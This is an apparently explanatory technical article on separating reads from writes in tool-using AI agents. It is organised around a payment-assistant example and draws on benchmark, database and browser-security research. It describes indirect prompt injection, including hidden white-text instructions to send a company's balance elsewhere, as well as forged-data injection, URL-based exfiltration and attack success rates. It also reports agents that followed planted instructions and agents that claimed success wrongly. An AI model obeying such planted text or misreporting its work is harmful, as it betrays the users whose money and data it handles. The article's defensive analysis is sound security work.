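# Read-write separation for AI agents whose read results feed later writes

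## How an agent turns what it reads into what it changes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions for jobs such as searching a mailbox, querying a database, editing a file or moving money. A read tool returns information and should change nothing. A state-changing tool, or write tool, alters stored data or acts on the outside world, for instance by sending a message or a payment. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between retrieval tools and execution tools.

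Computer systems have long controlled reading and writing separately. A database administrator can let one account view payments and another make them, and an operating system can let a program read a file but not change it. These controls determine who may execute a write, but not where its content came from. That gap matters for agents because they often compose a write from what they have just read. A trusted employee may have permission to pay a bill while the account number on the payment comes from a stranger's email. Read-write separation for agents tries to control how what an agent reads influences what it writes, as well as who may write. Proposals range from read-only copies of the data to integrity labels, which mark whether untrusted parties could have influenced a piece of data.

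### The agent loop

Most agents run some version of the loop described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). The developer supplies a system message with general instructions, and the user adds a request. The program sends both to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs either an answer in ordinary language or a request to call a tool with arguments it has chosen. The program, not the model, runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs an answer instead of a tool call. The part of the agent that chooses the next call and its arguments is the planner, which in a simple agent is little more than the language model.

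Costa and colleagues also give the loop a mathematical form. They treat a tool as a function that takes the current state of the data, d, and some arguments, and returns a new state d′ and a text result. In these terms a read tool leaves d′ equal to d, and a write does not. They treat the model, M, as a function of the history and the set of tools T. With q for the user's request, c₁ for the first call, r₁ for its result and so on, each turn of the loop computes

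M(q, c₁, r₁, …, cₙ, rₙ; T) = a call to tool f with arguments a, or a final answer

On every turn, the model's input includes all earlier results. The loop doesn't confine the first result, r₁, to the step the agent fetched it for, so an email the agent opened first is still in the input when the model writes the arguments of a payment four steps later.

Each message in the history is marked with its role (system, user, assistant or tool), but the program turns the history into a single string before the model processes it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Training can make a model more likely to disregard commands in tool results, but those results remain in the input. It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a particular result influenced a particular call, because a text can influence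 the model's output even if none of its words are copied.

The model outputs either a final answer or a call to a tool f with arguments a. What the agent reads can therefore influence whether a write happens, which tool the model picks, and which arguments it passes. An account number copied into a payment can be inspected in the call's arguments, but a payment the agent wrongly failed to make leaves no call to inspect.

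### An invoice to pay

In an invented example, a user tells an office assistant to pay this morning's invoice from the company's printing supplier, but doesn't give an amount or an account. The assistant has three read tools (read_email, get_webpage and lookup_supplier, which queries the company's own supplier directory) and two state-changing tools (send_money and update_supplier_record).

The assistant calls read_email and gets back an invoice for 1,240 pounds, with an account number and a link to the supplier's website. It then calls lookup_supplier and gets back the directory entry, which has a different account number. The history now contains two account numbers for the one payment the user wants.

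This example shows all three influences. If the email had also contained a line withdrawing the invoice, the right course would have been to pay nothing, so a read would have determined whether the write happened. If the email had announced a change of bank and asked customers to amend their records, the model might have called update_supplier_record before or instead of send_money. The account number argument has to come from one of the two reads, and the amount can only come from the email, because neither the user nor the directory supplies it. An assistant that let nothing it had read reach send_money would be safe from forged invoices but unable to pay this one.

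### Planted instructions, planted values and honest errors

The two account numbers might differ for several reasons, and the best-known danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data that the agent will read and the agent follows it as an instruction. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls this agent hijacking. In the invoice case, the planted text might sit below the supplier's signature in white letters on a white background and tell any AI assistant that processes the message to send the company's balance to a third account first. The assistant would then be a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it, because it is allowed to move the company's money and the sender is not. Anthropic writes in its system card for the model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that such attacks scale well, because one text on a public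 web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, even if the attacker hasn't picked a target.

An attacker can also succeed without giving the assistant instructions. Kim and colleagues list injected instructions separately from what they call malicious data injection, in which the attacker supplies plain data, such as a false value for a financial parameter, and waits for a sensitive operation to use it. A forged invoice with the forger's account number on it is an example. A filter that looks for commands hidden in the email would find none, and the assistant would carry out the user's request with the wrong account number.

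The account number in the email may also be wrong by mistake, because a clerk at the printing company mistyped it. Or the supplier may have changed banks last month, so the email is right and the directory is out of date. In both cases, the assistant receives much the same text as it would from the forger, and the digits pass from read_email to send_money by the same path. Costa and colleagues note that even when all the data is trustworthy, models can misread what the user wanted or make unnecessary calls.

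A good record of the run would not establish which account to pay. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, distinguishes influence from support, since a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A log may prove that the account number on a payment came from this morning's email, but not that the printing company owns that account.

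So teaching models to ignore planted commands, however well it works, addresses only one cause of a bad payment. Controlling the path from the read to the write could in principle catch the forged value and the typing error too, but it would also hinder the payment of correct invoices.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks across four simulated settings: a workspace with email, calendar and files; a travel agency; a bank; and the chat service Slack. In one banking task, which closely resembles the invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. The tools read and modify a simulated state, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, and some tasks need as many as 18 tool calls.

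Each setting also has injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals. One in the banking setting is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The first version had 629 pairs: 240 for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900. The designers put the attack text in places that the agent has to read to do its task and where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as the body of an email.

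AgentDojo reports two main measures. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, measured both with and without an attack. Under attack, a task counts only if the agent completes it without side effects that serve the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of pairs, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal, in which the agent carries out that goal. Both measures are needed because an agent that never calls a tool has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Ordinary code scores each run by comparing the simulated state before and after it. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

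In their 2024 tests, every model solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. These results come from GPT-4o and other models of its time, and Costa and colleagues tested their defence on GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model. Results this old are still useful for comparing two defences on the same model, but they are a poor guide to how today's agents behave.

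More recent results vary widely. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's four settings, appending a fixed attack text to the output of a tool under the attacker's control. The attack succeeded 37.5% of the time on average, with rates of 8.8% for Gemini-3-Flash and 54.9% for GPT-4.1. The average includes several older and smaller models, so it probably overstates the risk with the best current ones. But a low rate on one channel may not carry over to another. When they moved the same text from the tool's output to its description, the success rate rose to 74.6% for Gemini-3-Flash and fell to 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

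Human attackers are more effective than a fixed text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with researchers from several AI developers and from the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026).

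Anthropic's system card reports results on a successor benchmark with 28 new scenarios, whose harms include unintended payments, and 1,130 attacks that had worked across many models. A single attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic was testing its own product, but extra safeguards on its side are unlikely to explain the gap, because it ran its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some.

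Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests on each new model release. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, Anthropic's models slightly more often, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

The test is harder when attackers refine their texts against the test scenarios. The table shows Anthropic's results for its models with extended thinking and without safeguards. It gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in the browser.

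| Setting | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.31%; 7 of 40 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 |

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large. Yet the 0.56% success rate in coding means about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, enough to break about a third of the scenarios. Mythos 5 resisted nearly every attack in coding, but almost three in ten attempts succeeded against it in the browser. Anthropic considers its test deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers seldom know the deployment they are targeting and risk detection when they try repeatedly. That seems fair for many uses, but it is less reassuring for a mailbox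 that accepts invoices from anyone. With filters on both incoming tool results and outgoing calls, no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded, though a filter on incoming results alone left 4 of the 40 coding scenarios vulnerable.

All of these figures measure how often planted instructions succeed. A model that scored zero on all of them could still copy a forger's account number into send_money, so better models do not solve the invoice problem. The program around the model would have to limit how the email can affect the payment, but the payment needs at least the amount, 1,240 pounds, from that same email. Can a system keep reading and writing separate when the agent has to build the write from what it read?

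## What databases guarantee when they separate reads from writes

Databases have several well-tested ways to separate reads from writes, and agent developers can use all of them. Writes that depend on earlier reads cause problems in databases too, and some of the remedies also work for agents.

### Replicas, read-only access and CQRS

A busy database often runs on several servers. The primary accepts changes, and the replicas, also called standbys, hold copies and answer queries. The application, or a proxy in front of the servers, routes each request, so a payment goes to the primary, while a search through last year's payments can go to any replica. The office assistant could work this way too, with lookup_supplier connected to a replica and update_supplier_record to the primary.

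A replica cannot record changes of its own. In PostgreSQL, the primary enters every change in a write-ahead log, and the replica replays that log. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* explains that a transaction on the replica never receives a transaction ID and cannot write to the log, so commands such as INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE produce an error. A query that advances a counter also produces an error, even though it looks like a read. A write sent to the replica by mistake therefore fails and leaves the replica's data unchanged.

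Replication lag is the delay between a change on the primary and its appearance on a replica. Tantor Labs' *High Availability, Load Balancing, and Replication* explains that with synchronous replication, a change counts as committed only once all servers have committed it, so they all give consistent answers, whereas an asynchronous replica may return old data for a while.

A single server can also restrict writes. A read-only role is an account that can view a table but has no permission to change it. During a read-only transaction, the database rejects changes even from an account that could normally make them. An agent that can send any command could end that transaction and start an ordinary one, so the role is the safer control. On a PostgreSQL replica, the read-only setting is always on and clients can't change it. This setting protects only the local data. According to PostgreSQL's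 documentation, a session on a replica can still write to another database through the dblink extension, and functions can act outside the database.

Command query responsibility segregation (CQRS) applies the same idea inside an application. The application uses one data model to handle commands, which change data, and to enforce business rules. It uses a separate model, arranged for fast lookup, to answer queries. In an accounts system, the command to pay an invoice might check spending limits, while the finance team's dashboard reads a prepared list of unpaid invoices. The application often updates that list after the command finishes, so the dashboard can lag as a replica does.

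These arrangements guarantee that a write runs only where writes are permitted and under a database account with the right to make it. They don't check where the written values came from, so a payment to the bank account on a forged invoice can run on the primary under an authorised database account without breaking any rule.

### An old balance and two payments

Reads and writes overlap even when separate servers handle them. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), which describes Amazon's distributed database, points out that most SQL writes are also reads, since an UPDATE has to find a row before changing it. Errors can occur when the data changes between a read and the write that relies on it.

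A stale read returns a value that a newer change has already replaced. Suppose the company has 2,000 pounds in its account, and two assistants each have an invoice for 1,240 pounds to pay. The first reads the balance, finds enough money and pays, which leaves a balance of 760 pounds on the primary. The replica hasn't replayed that change yet, so the second assistant reads 2,000 pounds from it and approves its payment as well. The primary subtracts another 1,240 pounds, and the account is 480 pounds overdrawn.

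The result is different if each assistant works out the new balance and writes it back. Both read 2,000, both calculate 760 and both write 760. The record now shows 760 pounds, although 2,480 have left the account. This is a lost update, which Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, define as a transaction overwriting a value that another transaction has changed since the first one read it. In their notation, r1 is a read by transaction 1, w2 a write by transaction 2 and c a commit, which makes a transaction's changes permanent:

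r1[x=2000] r2[x=2000] w2[x=760] c2 w1[x=760] c1

Write skew is harder to spot because the two transactions change different data, so neither overwrites the other. Berenson and colleagues give the example of a bank that lets one account go negative as long as the customer's accounts together do not. Say the company has two accounts with 1,000 pounds in each. One assistant checks the total of 2,000 pounds and pays 1,240 from the first account, while the other checks the same total and pays 1,240 from the second. Either payment alone would leave a total of 760 pounds, which the bank allows, but together they leave the company 480 pounds overdrawn.

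Agents produce the same pattern in code. In an example from *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), one agent finds no references to a definition and deletes it, while another sees the definition and adds a reference to it.

Keeping agents' writes apart doesn't prevent errors caused by outdated reads. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran two agents on a live cluster of servers. One had to repair every service running a faulty version, and the other had to set up a trial copy of one service. The second agent read the faulty version number before the repair and built its copy from it. The first had listed the services before the copy existed, so it didn't repair the copy. The agents never wrote to the same object, and both reported success even though the copy was still running the faulty version.

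### Remedies and the agent's pause

The simplest remedy is to read from the primary. This avoids replication lag, but the data can still change after the read. The problem is worse for an agent because, as Lyu and colleagues note, a value it has read stays unchanged in the conversation history and the model treats it as current on every later turn.

A version check, or compare-and-set, catches such a change when an assistant writes. The database stores a version number with each row and raises it at every change. If both assistants read the balance at version 17, each sends an update that applies only if the version is still 17. The first payment succeeds and raises the version to 18. The second matches no row and fails, so the second assistant has to read the balance again and finds 760 pounds. A developer can also put the business rule in the write itself, so that it subtracts 1,240 pounds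 only if the balance is at least 1,240.

Serializable transactions give the broadest protection. The database guarantees the same result as running the transactions one at a time in some order, which rules out lost updates and write skew. Many systems use the weaker snapshot isolation. Each transaction reads from a fixed snapshot, and if two overlapping transactions write the same item, only the first to commit succeeds. This prevents lost updates but allows write skew. *TOKI* (2026), a study of memory for language-model agents, tested for write skew in PostgreSQL 17.10 with 30 runs at each isolation level. Write skew occurred in every run at the two weaker levels and in none at the serializable level, where the database aborted one of the two writers.

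*Aurora DSQL* offers only snapshot isolation, and its customers avoid write skew by locking rows they have read or by designing tables so that conflicting actions write to the same row. These methods work less well when an agent's read affects someone else's write. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a triage agent that read a ticket and handed it to the next agent while the ticket's author was still revising it. The next agent received the old version because the triage agent wrote nothing, so snapshot isolation had no write to check for conflicts.

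None of these guarantees covers a read made before the transaction began. To cover everything an agent has read, the transaction would have to stay open while the model generates its output. Databases are designed for transactions that last milliseconds, but an agent's transaction would last seconds or minutes. If the database locks everything the agent has read, other agents wait. If it lets all the agents proceed and checks for conflicts at the end, a conflict can discard minutes of work. Berenson and colleagues warned in 1995 that long updates competing with short ones would probably abort.

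Lyu and colleagues compared ways of coordinating agents on ten workloads in which the agents competed for the same data. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which agents wait for each other indefinitely, and was only 1.04 times as fast as running agents one at a time. Checking for conflicts at the end caused 0.95 aborts per trial, was slower than running agents one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. With no coordination, only 13% of trials passed. Their own system notifies an agent when something it read has changed and lets the model repair the affected steps. It was 1.4 times as fast as running agents one at a time, but its guarantee depends on the model judging each change correctly, and an inexpensive model misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials.

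*Position* (2026) urges designers of multi-agent systems to take such conflicts seriously and to adapt database methods rather than copy them unchanged. Short checks at the moment of the write are the easiest to adapt, because they don't limit how long the model can reason beforehand. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several of these checks on PostgreSQL with sixteen kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. A script changed the data just before the write, and only some of the changes made the write unsafe. With no check, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. A separate check shortly before the write did no better, because the script changed the data between the check and the write. Checks built into the write let no unsafe write through in the main test, but they differed in how much legitimate work they blocked.

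| The write goes ahead only if | Share of harmless changes that blocked it | Share of all actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| nothing in the database has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| the row's version is the same | 80% | 38.1% |
| the facts the action depends on still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

Some changes did rule the action out, so no check could have allowed everything to complete. Checking the facts is clearly the least disruptive option, but it covers only the facts the developer listed. All five hazards that Zheng and colleagues added outside that list went undetected.

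Serializable transactions safely completed as many actions as the check on the facts did, and took a median of 0.68 milliseconds. They were that short because the model had already proposed the action, and the program read, checked and wrote the data without calling the model again. Serializable transactions therefore work for agents if the model runs outside them, but the developer has to write the check as code.

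Safety also depends on whether the model or the program supplies the version number. When the model copied it into the proposed write, 4.9% of decisions across three small models led to unsafe writes. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one in its input in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the row had since advanced to that number. When the program recorded the version itself, there were no unsafe writes.

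### Checks that expire before the action

Security researchers call this kind of gap a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a program acts on the result of a check after the thing it checked has changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark for these flaws, TOCTOU-Bench, from the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that need at least two tool calls. They reviewed the correct call sequences by hand and judged that 56 contained a read whose result could change before a later call relied on it. These labels mark possible flaws, not successful attacks.

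The paper tested three defences, mainly with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Fusing two tools into one, so that the model doesn't pause between them, shortened the gap far more than the other defences did. With all three defences, the gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. The shorter gap is the more reliable result, because the paper doesn't explain how that 12% fits with the 56 vulnerable tasks out of 66.

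Fusing the read and the write has a drawback that the timings don't measure. If the assistant had one tool that looked up the supplier and immediately paid it, the model wouldn't receive the directory's account number before the payment, so it couldn't detect that the invoice gives a different one.

The gap between reading and writing is longer for agents that operate a web browser. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one case, the user asks for a ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model computes its next action. All ten agents failed that case. Three coped with layout changes because they selected buttons by identity rather than screen position, but that didn't help when the price changed and the button stayed the same.

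Telling one of the agents to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then had the program record changes to the page and cancel the action if there were any, which stopped the failure in all 14 cases. This shortened the gap between reading the page and acting on it from around 10 seconds of planning to 0.13 seconds, but couldn't eliminate it because browsers have no command that checks a page and acts on it in a single step. One of their proposed fixes is an action that the browser performs only if a stated condition still holds, which would work like a database's compare-and-set.

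Evidence on these flaws is still limited. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, placed only two papers in this category.

### Transactions for agents

A database transaction also groups several changes so that they all take effect or none do. This could help agents, because an agent that fails halfway through a task may already have changed some records and sent some messages. Several groups proposed transactions for agents in 2026, but these can't work exactly as they do in a database, because a sent email can't be rolled back the way a change to a file can.

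*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by sorting actions according to whether the system can undo them. When booking a holiday, for example, the agent reserves the hotel immediately, and the system cancels the reservation if a later step fails. The system holds the confirmation email until the whole task is ready to commit. In 500 trials where the task failed and no email should have gone out, Atomix sent none, while a system that relied on undoing actions afterwards sent 400. This result depends on correct labels. Atomix sent 300 emails when the developers deliberately misclassified the email action.

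Atomix also tracks what the agent read and aborts the transaction if that data has changed. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four simulated agents trying to cancel and modify the same orders. There were 4.97 conflicts per run with no protection, 4.91 when each tool call was locked separately, and none with Atomix. The separate locks barely helped because each was released before the agent finished planning.

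*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The system makes file changes in a temporary copy, holds outgoing messages and examines everything together before committing. In 45 risky workflows it stopped every forbidden action, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. One such workflow might summarise a log that contains a password and post the summary to a chat channel. A transaction alone would not catch this, so Cordon also records which results influenced which actions.

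Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, go further and ask that a committed result match the user's intent and the available evidence. Their system checks for execution errors, considers the model's confidence and its review of its own work, and retries when something seems wrong. They report a 10.6% improvement over other agents on data-analysis benchmarks. These checks are useful but weaker than a database guarantee, because a model can be confident that a forged invoice is genuine.

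These methods let the company ensure that its assistant acts on a current balance, that two payments don't conflict, and that a failed task leaves no half-finished changes in the company's own records. The forged invoice would still pass all of these checks. A developer could add a condition that the account number must match the supplier directory, and the database would enforce it exactly. That would block the forged invoice, but it would also block an invoice from a genuine supplier who changed banks last month. The condition would also rely on a directory that the assistant can edit with update_supplier_record, perhaps because of an email it read the day before.

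## Sorting tools into reads and writes

A database can block a write because it executes every command itself. An agent's tools are separate functions, often running on someone else's server, and the program around the model has only each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. Before that program can let lookup_supplier run freely and hold send_money for a check, someone has to label each tool as a read or a write.

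### Who decides a tool's class

A tool's developer is the obvious person to classify it as a read or a write, because they know what the code does. A company that deploys an agent can also review the tools by hand. That is manageable for a few dozen tools, but if another company wrote them, the reviewer may be able to see only their descriptions.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. A server offers the tools. A client, part of the program around the model, fetches the list of tools and passes the model's calls to the server. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach annotations to each tool, including four hints about its behaviour.

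| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite data, not only add to it | true | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
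| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

In the invoice example, lookup_supplier would have readOnlyHint set to true and openWorldHint set to false. For send_money, idempotentHint should be false, because a client that retried the call after a lost connection might pay the supplier twice. If the developer leaves the hints out, every tool counts by default as a potentially destructive write, so a strict client would ask the user to approve each directory lookup. The protocol's maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) that many servers omit the hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

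Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current July 2026 specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The documentation for the protocol's C# SDK, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on hints from an untrusted server. A dishonest operator could set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files, and a client that skips confirmation for reads would run it without asking the user.

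This leaves the client to decide which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed. That is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers, but much less so for a server that an employee found online. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original design discussion what a client could do with a flag it can't trust. The maintainers' answer is to use hints for convenience, such as deciding when to show a confirmation, and to rely on network controls or sandboxing (running the tool in a closed-off environment) for guarantees.

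Even an honest developer can't always choose the right hint. One of the specification's examples is execute_sql, a tool that runs whatever database query the model passes to it, so it can list unpaid invoices or delete them. Marking it as a write is safe but forces the user to confirm every query, while marking it as a read is wrong for some queries. A company can avoid the problem by offering narrower tools, such as one that only lists invoices. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, set up a group to consider changes, including annotations that vary from call to call. A server's list of tools may also change, so a manual review of the tools can go out of date.

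### Read-only and planning modes

Once the tools have classes, a program can switch off all the writes at once. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a program of this kind. It runs agents on the user's own machine, usually inside another application, and checks every call that the model proposes before executing it. It has four permission modes:

- Read-only mode allows reading and searching and refuses every tool without a read-only flag.
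- Plan mode allows the agent to inspect things and work out a plan, but refuses changes to files, to the agent's stored memory and to its tasks.
- Workspace-write mode allows controlled edits within a project, asks the user about broad shell commands and network actions, and refuses destructive commands.
- Full-access mode allows ordinary tools but still blocks actions that the program treats as high-risk.

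The program first refuses anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions. If it is in read-only mode, it then refuses any tool without the flag. Next it applies restrictions specific to the run, then the surrounding application's rules, then the current mode's rules. If no rule matches, it asks the user about tools that require confirmation and allows the rest. An application rule that permits send_money can't override read-only mode, because the program checks for that mode first. In the published procedure, the same rule would override plan mode, because the program applies the application's rules before the mode's.

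Both modes depend on the flags. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that tool descriptions may be incomplete, out of date or deliberately misleading, and they did not measure how often the checks decide correctly. In their customer support example, the agent may send a reply only if the call includes a confidence score of at least 0.9, but the model supplies that score itself after reading the customer's message. A message that misleads the model about the reply could also raise its confidence.

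In read-only mode, the invoice assistant could open the email, look up the supplier and tell the user that the account numbers differ. For many jobs, a report like this is all the user needs. But the assistant could also report the forged number as the correct one, and the user might then make the payment by hand. Switching to full access lets the assistant pay, but the email stays in its history and can still influence the payment, because the modes only control when the agent can write.

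### Websites an agent may read or act on

Sorting tools is less useful in a web browser, where an agent does nearly everything by clicking, typing and opening pages, because the same click tool can open a menu or submit a payment. Google's design for Chrome sorts websites instead. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins, read-only and read-writable. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port that browsers use to tell sites apart. The agent may take in content from both sets, but it may click and type only on read-writable origins.

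Each task has its own sets, so a site can be writable in one task and inaccessible in the next. When the agent's planner proposes a new origin, a separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's request. That function doesn't receive web content, so text planted on a page can't influence it directly. If a page contains a frame from an origin outside the sets, such as an advertisement, the browser doesn't pass the frame's content to the model. Chrome also divides the agent's other tool calls into reads and writes and checks that they suit the task.

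For the invoice, the supplier's website would be read-only and the bank's website read-writable. A forged page on the supplier's site couldn't make the assistant type into an unrelated site, such as the user's personal email. It could still show a false account number, and the design lets data pass from readable sites to writable ones because shopping or paying a bill would otherwise be impossible. The remaining protections are Chrome's request for the user's approval before a purchase or payment and a second model that checks whether each action serves the user's goal. That model receives only a description of the action, which shields it from planted text but gives it little basis for detecting a false account number.

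The first version simplified the design by tracking only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tightening them. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes tests from early 2026 in which an attack stole data across sites through OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. The tests also found the preconditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini.

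### Reads that change or reveal something

The C# documentation defines a read-only tool as one that has no side effects beyond using computing resources and doesn't create, update or delete data in any system. Few tools strictly meet that definition. If read_email marks an invoice as read, a colleague who works through unread messages may never open it. A lookup in an outside company's database is usually logged there, and a record of searches for a particular firm can reveal that a takeover is under discussion.

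Database queries can have larger effects, such as advancing a counter or calling an outside function, and a read-only setting in the tool may not prevent them. In 2025, security researchers reported that the read-only mode of a reference MCP server for Postgres could be bypassed.

Arguments can also carry information out. To fetch a web page, get_webpage sends an address to the page's server, and the model can write anything into that address. Text planted in an email could tell the assistant to open a page on the attacker's site and add the company's bank balance to the end of the link. The attacker would find the balance in the site's log even if the page didn't exist. To guard against this, Chrome's design restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. MCP has a smaller version of this problem. A server can have the client copy chosen arguments into the headers of a web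 request, where proxies and other equipment along the way can read them, so the specification advises developers not to do this with passwords or personal data.

A developer could honestly set readOnlyHint to true on get_webpage, because fetching a page doesn't normally modify anything. The fetch can still disclose data, though. openWorldHint is more relevant to that risk, but it applies to both web searches and outgoing messages, and it doesn't indicate whether a tool can reach private data.

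A tool's danger also depends on which other tools the agent has. The Model Context Protocol maintainers borrow Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak data if an attacker controls one piece of text that it reads. The invoice assistant gets all three from just two read tools. Its read_email tool provides both the private data and the untrusted content, and get_webpage provides the way to send data out. Removing send_money and update_supplier_record would protect the company's money and records, but the assistant could still leak data.

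### An audit that exempts reads

Despite these problems, the sorting can be useful if it spares harmless lookups from checks meant for payments and messages. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured how much it helps. Before running the experiment, Shavit classified the 69 distinct tools in AgentDojo by hand from their descriptions. Forty-four were local reads, which return the user's own mail, files, chats, bookings or bank data. Twenty-four were writes or other outward actions. The remaining tool, get_webpage, was an external read because the URL it requests can carry data out.

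The audit begins before the agent reads anything, when a language model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write a plan. The plan lists the tools the task should need (an allowlist), any limits on their arguments that follow from the request, and any necessary order. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, which takes about six microseconds. It blocks a call if the tool isn't in the plan or an earlier step is incomplete, and flags it for review if the arguments break a limit. With the exemption, local reads skip these checks.

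Shavit replayed AgentDojo's published logs of GPT-4o from May 2024, without running the agent again, and worked out which calls the audit would have stopped. In those logs, 300 of the 629 attacks succeeded. Shavit used 21 tasks for development and the other 76 for the results below, which are averaged over three plans per task. An attack counts as successful if it worked in the original run and the audit would have let the relevant malicious call through. The table gives the attack success rate for the first malicious call of any kind and for the harmful step, meaning the first malicious call that isn't a local read. The last two columns come from runs without an attack, and the flagged tasks include the blocked ones.

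| Checks applied | Attack success, first malicious call | Attack success, harmful step | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 45.7% | – | – |
| Allowlist | 10.2% | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and argument limits | 5.5% | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and order | 8.1% | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Full audit | 3.3% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
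| Allowlist, local reads exempt | 17.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Allowlist and argument limits, local reads exempt | 13.4% | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Full audit, local reads exempt | 11.4% | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |
| Full audit, local reads and get_webpage exempt | 14.9% | 5.8% | 26.8% | 17.5% |

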